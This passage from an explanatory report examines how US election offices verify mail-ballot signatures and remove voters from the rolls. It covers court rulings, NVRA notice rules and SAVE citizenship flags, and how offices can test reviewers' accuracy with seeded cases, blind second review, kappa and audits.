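| Whose burden matters most? | The voter who loses the ballot | Voters as a whole |
| Result | Law unconstitutional | Signature checks continue |

Whose burden is counted makes a large difference when mistakes are rare. If a signature check wrongly rejects one ballot in 200, it barely burdens the average voter, but each voter whose ballot is rejected loses their vote.

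Judge Smith's reading of "liberty" and "property" also has the odd result that people can claim a right to fair procedure when they wrongly lose welfare benefits, which courts can treat as property, but not when they wrongly lose a vote. Voters can still argue that a rule denies them equal protection, but that claim does not focus on whether the office gave them a chance to respond.

The 2020 ruling was a prediction about who would win the case, made two weeks before a presidential election. Judge Patrick Higginbotham agreed to suspend the order only because courts should not change election rules so late. *Richardson v. Flores* (Duncan, 2022) cancelled the order because the voters had sued the wrong official. Local officials check the signatures. The decision left the due process question open.

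The Texas Secretary of State (2022) later told the Supreme Court that the state had changed its signature checks during the appeal. A 2021 law gave voters a chance to correct some signature problems, so the Fifth Circuit's description of the procedure is out of date.

Several other trial courts have agreed with the one in New Hampshire, but in 2020 Judge Smith could find no federal appeals court that had. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Tennessee, had ruled in 2008 that the right to vote is not a liberty interest for this purpose. A voter's chance to correct a problem therefore depends heavily on state law.

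### Notice before removal from the voter roll

Voter rolls raise the same problem, but federal law gives much more protection to people who seem to have moved than to people who seem to be noncitizens. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, an office that suspects a voter has moved must send a notice. If the voter confirms a move out of the area, the office can remove them at once. If the voter doesn't reply, they stay on the roll until after the second federal general election, two to four years later, and can keep their registration by voting in the meantime.

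About 70 percent of these notices go unreturned, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. One reason is that offices often send them to the voter's old address. In 2010, Orange County, California, gave the credit agency Experian the records of 1,000 inactive voters, and Experian found a newer address for more than half. Voters were far more likely to respond to a notice sent to the new address than to the old one. The county used outside data like this to update 74,100 records between 2012 and 2020.

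The long wait protects people who miss a letter, but it leaves out-of-date entries on the roll. Michigan had 8.2 million registered voters in 2022 and only 7.6 million adult residents, because about 11 percent of the entries belonged to people waiting for removal. Critics have taken such totals as a sign of fraud.

The wait is also the same however strong the evidence is. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the law requires no particular amount of evidence before an office starts the process, so a returned postcard and a precise match with another state's records lead to the same procedure.

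The Bipartisan Policy Center proposes that Congress rank the kinds of evidence and let offices act faster on the strongest. It suggests that strong evidence should include a match on name, date of birth and at least one more field, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number or an address. Crosscheck programme records show why the extra field matters. In 2012, Iowa had 34,900 matches on name and birth date in which both records included those four digits. The digits differed in 8,913 of these matches, about a quarter, and most of those 8,913 pairs of records probably belonged to different people.

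This applies the cost rule for thresholds to procedure, since an office needs less confirmation from the voter when a mistake is less likely. The hard part is grading the evidence correctly, because a ranking based only on the number of matching fields would treat a naturalised citizen's outdated Social Security entry as very strong evidence that the person is not a citizen.

Federal law has no equivalent notice procedure for suspected noncitizens, so their protection depends largely on the state. SAVE flags 18 in every 100,000 voters, and about 4 of the 18 are citizens. Suppose a state writes to all 18 and removes everyone who doesn't reply. If 70 percent of the citizens don't reply, as with suspected movers, about 3 of the 4 will lose their registration. The letters would cut the share of removals that are wrong only from 22 to about 17 percent. Citizens who still live at their registered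 address would probably reply more often than suspected movers do, but the example shows that letters achieve little when the state treats a missing reply as grounds for removal.

The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends letting flagged voters affirm their citizenship before election officials remove them from the rolls. A noncitizen could lie, but a false claim of citizenship is a crime and can lead to deportation. Officials could also investigate a doubtful affirmation, whereas they have nothing to check if the voter doesn't respond.

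### The 90-day limit

The 1993 law also requires states to finish any systematic programme for removing ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. It makes exceptions for people who have died, asked to leave the roll, or lost the right to vote through a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. The limit gives voters time to correct a mistake, because a citizen who learns of a removal in late October may not be able to fix it before election day.

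Courts have disagreed about whether the 90-day limit covers noncitizens. Florida used SAVE to look for them before the 2012 election, and in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014) a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had broken the limit. In 2024, Virginia cancelled about 1,600 registrations of suspected noncitizens during the 90 days, after writing to them and giving them 14 days to respond. The state argued that the limit protects only people who were once eligible to vote, which noncitizens were not. That argument depends on the flags being right, but the limit exists partly because some will be wrong.

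A trial court ordered Virginia to restore the registrations, and an appeals court largely agreed. On October 30, 2024, six days before the election, the Supreme Court let the state keep the removals in place while the case continued. The Court gave no reasons, so the order did not settle what the law means.

Even under the stricter reading in *Arcia*, an office may remove someone at any time after an individual investigation. An official who receives a flag in October can still phone the voter, check the licence file and ask for proof of citizenship. SAVE flags so few voters that most counties would have time to do this for each of them.

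## How can an office test whether its review works?

An election office knows how many ballots it rejected and how often its reviewers overruled the software, but it rarely knows which of those decisions were right, because usually only the voter could say who signed the envelope. Forensic laboratories have the same problem. Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program*, write that casework can't validate handwriting examiners, who mostly have no indisputable way of knowing whether their opinions were correct.

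The override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers reverse, is not a reliable measure of how carefully they work, because very different offices can have the same rate. In each of three invented offices, the software flags 10,000 envelopes and reviewers overturn 100 of the flags.

| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
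| B | 5,000 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Offices A, B and C all report an override rate of 1 percent, but the reviewers in A make no mistakes, those in B let 4,900 wrong flags stand, and those in C do no better than chance. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because an official who never disagrees with the software may be checking cases carefully or not checking them at all. An office can interpret its override rate only if it knows the right answers to some of the cases.

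### Seeded cases

The most direct test is to mix cases whose answers the office already knows into reviewers' normal work. In signature checks, the office can use genuine signatures to measure false rejections and imitations to measure false acceptances. Reviewers must not know which cases are tests. In a 1977 study, crime laboratories made both kinds of error more often on samples disguised as casework than on samples they knew were tests.

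Signatures that voters confirmed during a cure make good test cases for genuine signatures, and Washington's counties have collected roughly 107,000 of them since 2020. Each had already been challenged, though, so they are harder to judge than average. To measure its ordinary false rejection rate, an office should also collect signatures from volunteers whose reference records resemble those of other voters.

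Good imitations take more work than a clerk's quick copy. In a study by Found and Rogers, two people practised a man's or a woman's signature 15 times a day for a week, and made 12 attempts after each day's practice. Handwriting examiners, given 21 genuine samples for comparison, still recognised 95 percent of these imitations as simulated.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes what is probably the largest published programme of seeding in a forensic laboratory. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mostly for the city's police, submitted 973 test cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Its quality staff invented suspects, addresses and offences, and packaged the evidence as the police would. Analysts completed 901 of the cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

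Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. In an election office, reviewers might recognize a test from an unusually clean scan or several odd signatures in a row.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of the completed cases were chemical tests of blood or seized drugs and only 107 were fingerprint comparisons. The laboratory also counted some non-answers as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 seeded cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never wrongly matched or excluded an item, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a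 definite answer, including 74 percent of those in which the items came from different guns. An election office should therefore score each seeded case by whether the ballot would have counted.

Seeds can also expose mistakes in steps other than the comparison itself. In Houston, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for a fingerprint check, and the laboratory added another person to look for that box. Seeds can also reveal mistakes by the people who prepare them. One "cocaine" sample contained methamphetamine because the quality staff had contaminated it, so the analyst's surprising answer was right.

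### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose reviewers accept all 300 genuine signatures that an office has seeded. If they wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine signatures, they would still accept all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The office can therefore be 95 percent confident that their false rejection rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, if reviewers make no errors in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on their error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

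A 1 percent bound on the error rate is loose here because Washington counties challenge only about 1.2 percent of ballots for a mismatch. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 seeded cases without an error. Houston's 901 cases give a bound of 0.33 percent, but its 107 fingerprint comparisons alone give 2.8 percent.

The rule assumes that every seed is a separate trial. Three hundred signatures by one volunteer mostly test how well reviewers judge one person's handwriting. Found and Rogers counted two errors in 5,200 opinions, but both came from one answer booklet that examiners had completed jointly, so they were one mistake counted twice.

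Comparing groups takes many more seeds. Suppose an office wants an 80 percent chance of noticing that reviewers reject one group's genuine signatures twice as often as another's, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If *p* is the lower of the two error rates, the number of seeds needed for each group is about:

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − 2*p*)] / *p*²

| Lower error rate | Doubled rate | Seeds needed for each group |
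|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

At ten seconds each, 4,600 seeds would take reviewers about 13 hours, but few counties could collect that many signatures. A state could pool the results from all its counties. An office could also use harder seeds, such as cured signatures. If reviewers wrongly reject 10 percent of those, 200 per group are enough to detect a doubling of that rate, although error rates on harder seeds will not apply to ordinary envelopes.

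The office should plant imitations sparingly. People catch more mismatches when mismatches are common, so planting many imitations in one week would overstate the share of mismatches that reviewers catch in a normal week, and might make them more suspicious of genuine voters.

### Blind second review

A second reviewer can judge a sample of real cases without seeing the first result. This shows how much a decision depends on who makes it, though not which decision is correct. Firearms examiners in Houston did 40 second examinations without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion. They knew they were taking part in blind checks, and they reached a different conclusion in eight. In the FBI unit that wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, verifiers knew the first examiner's conclusion. The unit had gone years, and thousands of identifications, without a dispute between an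 examiner and a verifier. Bullets may be harder to compare than fingerprints, but the difference is large enough to suggest that seeing the first answer makes reviewers less likely to disagree.

The Washington State Auditor's Office carried out a second review of 7,257 signatures from the 2020 general election. If matching software and the county had both accepted a signature, the auditors usually counted the decision as right without looking at the signature themselves. They examined the rest after taking the same training as county reviewers.

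At least one auditor disagreed with the county on 542 signatures, and most of the auditors who looked disagreed on 201. Two experienced employees of the Secretary of State then reviewed those 201 and disagreed with the county on 158. The disagreement rate is 7.5, 2.8 or 2.2 percent, depending on how many people have to disagree. *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates*, a presentation to legislators (Nelson, Frank and Huynh, 2022), reports that the 158 were made up of 106 of 4,675 accepted ballots and 52 of 2,582 rejected ones.

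The design favoured the counties because the Secretary of State's employees could clear decisions that the auditors had questioned, but never saw the ones that the auditors had approved.

After weighting the sample to represent 3.6 million ballots, the auditors estimated that 98.7 percent of county decisions were appropriate. The other 1.3 percent would be about 47,000 decisions, nearly all of them acceptances. By comparison, counties rejected fewer than 30,000 ballots over signatures in the whole state. Stricter reviewers would have questioned the 47,000 signatures, but most are probably genuine.

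### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they never look at the signatures. The kappa statistic corrects for this. The table applies the audit's estimates to 10,000 ballots, assuming that counties rejected 50 of them for a mismatch.

| | Auditors accept | Auditors reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| County accepts | 9,820 | 130 | 9,950 |
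| County rejects | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 9,821 | 179 | 10,000 |

They agree on 98.69 percent of ballots. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept 97.72 percent (0.995 × 0.9821) and both reject about 0.01 percent, so chance alone would produce 97.73 percent agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

(98.69 − 97.73) / (100 − 97.73) = 0.42

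A kappa of 0 means that two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The score of 0.42 reflects that at least one side rejected 180 of these ballots, but both sides rejected only 49.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases. In the audit's unweighted sample, where more than a third of the ballots were rejected ones, kappa is 0.95. An office should publish the whole table so that nobody can pick the more flattering figure. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since reviewers can share a bias.

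### Checking what the machine accepted

Some states already require offices to check a sample of the matches that a machine has accepted. Nevada Revised Statutes (2022) require a daily manual review of at least 1 percent of the signatures that a device has verified. At Clark County's 2020 volume, that would be about 1,360 signatures. Even if reviewers found no questionable signatures in that sample, about 300 could remain undetected among the rest.

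The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require a county to test its signature-verification device on at least the first 150 ballot envelopes of an election, then check a random 5% of the signatures the device accepts each day. If both members of a bipartisan pair of reviewers would have rejected a signature that the device accepted, the county must stop using the device until the county and the state have fixed the problem.

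The initial test can't justify much confidence. Even if the device accepted all 150 signatures and the pair agreed every time, they might still question up to 2 percent of its acceptances overall. If one envelope in 10,000 is forged, the batch has only a 1.5 percent chance of containing a forgery.

The shutdown rule may also discourage honest answers. Suppose a large county's software accepts 100,000 signatures, and a careful pair of reviewers would question one in 1,000. They would check 5,000, question about five, and almost certainly have to stop using the software in the middle of an election. They know that the software accepted every signature they are checking and that disagreeing with it will shut it down. Mixing in signatures that the software did not accept would keep reviewers from knowing its decision on each one. The state could also set a tolerance, so that one doubtful signature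 prompts a closer look and several trigger a shutdown.

An office needs a sample of rejections as well, because checking acceptances can't reveal a single false rejection.

### Comparing reviewers and counties

Colorado's rules also require clerks to audit each reviewer every day, and to retrain or remove anyone with an unexplained, irregular rate of acceptance, rejection or overturned decisions. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Compliance with procedures for checking signatures* requires periodic audits of employees. A later draft from the Colorado Secretary of State set the audit at 3 percent of each reviewer's or team's decisions, or five decisions, whichever is greater. Five correct decisions are weak evidence that a reviewer is accurate, since one who was wrong 45 percent of the time would get all five right about one time in 20. At 3 percent, a reviewer who makes 1,000 decisions a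 day would have 30 checked each day and 300 in ten days.

A reviewer's flag rate may be unusual only by chance. A reviewer who checks 2,000 envelopes and typically flags 1 percent will flag about 11 to 29 in most batches. Among 40 equally strict reviewers, about two would fall outside that range. The office has to assign envelopes at random, or the reviewer who gets the university's drop box will look too strict. Random assignment also allows a fair comparison of shifts, such as the first and last hours of a long day.

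Comparing counties is harder because each county reviews different voters' ballots. In Washington in 2020, rejection rates for unsigned and mismatched ballots ranged from 0.04 percent in Columbia County to 1.50 percent in Franklin County. After adjusting for age, race and other factors, the Washington State Auditor's Office estimated that ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for a mismatch as ballots in another. A state could send every county the same seeded signatures and reference records, so that any large differences in the results would come from the reviewers and their rules.

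### Following up with voters

When a voter cures a ballot, the office should tell the reviewer who flagged it. Decisions are harder to check when the voter never responds. The University of Washington's *Understanding Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* describes surveys and interviews that researchers used to learn about the cure process from voters whose ballots had been rejected. An office could do the same and ask voters whether they signed the envelope.

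A small sample that staff follow up persistently is better than a mass mailing. Letters to all 1,798 Maricopa County voters with rejected signatures in 2022 produced 15 replies. Suppose staff instead choose 100 such voters at random, and phone or visit until 80 answer. If ten of those say that somebody else signed, between 10 and 30 percent of the signatures in the sample are not genuine, depending on what the other 20 voters would have said. Some people may lie to protect a relative, so the office should make clear that it is checking its own work.

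### Cost, trust and fake ballots

Houston's programme needed more labour than money. Materials for the blood tests cost about $29,000 in 2018, but the firearms materials cost nothing because the laboratory used its own guns and others that the police were about to destroy. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme. Houston aimed for seeds to make up 5 percent of its casework. A county with 455,000 mail ballots could plant 3,000 seeds and add less than 1 percent to its reviewers' work.

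Few laboratories have published results from blind testing. In *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) describe a 2018 meeting where laboratory directors and quality managers discussed the obstacles. Staff may fear that managers want to catch them out. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found that those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favourably than other examiners did. Experience may have reassured them, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to start testing. The Houston laboratory made spotting tests a game, giving analysts a coffee-shop gift card for a correct guess and charging them a dollar for a wrong one. An election office could promise not to discipline anyone over a single missed seed, which would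 also be statistically sensible.

Unlike a fake drug sample, a fake ballot could end up in the count, where nobody could find it again. Signing another voter's name on a live envelope may also be a crime unless the law allows it as a test. Party observers who found unexplained false signatures would have good reason to object.

An office whose reviewers work on screens can avoid most of this by planting images that have no envelope or ballot behind them. The system would have to remove these seeds before staff reconcile their totals, and ensure that no voter receives a letter about one. State rules should authorise the practice, and the office should announce the number of seeds beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Image seeds don't test the scanner or the handling of paper, but a mock election can test both before real ballots arrive.

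Houston also had to keep its fake records out of other databases. It registered staff members' fingerprints under five false names in the local police database only. It used those prints only in property and nonviolent cases, because its normal procedure did not send prints from such cases to state or federal databases.

### A test batch for SAVE

Database checks are easier to test because an office can submit records without affecting a real decision. Soon after the 2025 overhaul of SAVE, the Institute for Responsive Government proposed that states test the system with records of confirmed citizens, such as people who had shown a passport at a licensing office, along with fabricated records of noncitizens.

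A state should choose a batch that oversamples the citizens most likely to have outdated or missing records. If SAVE wrongly flags one citizen in 25,000, a random batch of 1,000 would have only a 4 percent chance of revealing a wrong flag, and the state would have to test 75,000 citizens without finding one to show that the rate was no higher than that. If SAVE wrongly flagged 2 percent of recently naturalised citizens, a batch of 150 of them would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one wrong flag. The state should also follow each case through any manual search, because a 2017 government review found that 15 to 19 percent of SAVE queries needed further checking.

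The fabricated records would be less useful because the institute wants them to match nothing in the federal files. They would test how SAVE handles a person it can't find, but most real noncitizens on a voter roll probably have a federal record. The institute chose invented people to avoid putting real noncitizens at risk. The agency could still avoid that risk by adding fictitious noncitizens to a test copy of its database, as Houston did with its false names. This would show whether SAVE finds a noncitizen with a complete record, but not how many real noncitizens have no record.

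### Audit proposals in California

California's *Assembly Bill No. 25* (2025), as amended that February, would require the State Auditor to review random samples of each county's signature comparisons and report within 90 days of every election. A county with an error rate of 5 percent or more would have to write a plan to correct the problem.

The 5 percent limit would catch almost nothing if it applied to all comparisons together. A county that rejected 1 percent of its ballots could be wrong about every rejection and still have an error rate near 1 percent. Separate limits for accepted and rejected signatures would fix this. Another problem is that the auditor would check whether officials followed the rules for comparing signatures, and a reviewer can follow every rule and still reject a genuine signature.

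The UCLA Voting Rights Project's *Improving Signature Verification and Curing Processes in California* proposes that counties conduct audits every election cycle, examining rejection and cure rates by race and ethnicity, as well as training, software and adherence to the rules. Rates by group can't isolate reviewers' mistakes, but an office could measure those directly by giving reviewers test signatures with known answers and randomly assigned printed names.

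The project also wants NIST to test vendors' signature software for accuracy and bias. Counties now depend heavily on the sellers for this information. The product page for Parascript's *SignatureXpert.AI* reports that a study in a Colorado county confirmed the software's accuracy, but it gives no error rates or sample size and doesn't explain how anyone knew which signatures were genuine. If the study compared the software with staff decisions, it measured agreement rather than accuracy, and high agreement is easy to get when nearly every signature is genuine. Sellers also choose which studies to publicise, and the Colorado county's threshold and reference records may differ from the buyer's.

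Washington's audit has a related weakness, because it used Parascript's software to help decide which signatures people should examine. If the software and a county made the same mistake, the auditors would probably have missed it. A NIST test could run every vendor's software on the same signatures with known answers. Counties would still need their own seeds, because a national test can't reproduce a county's reference records or its staff's habits.
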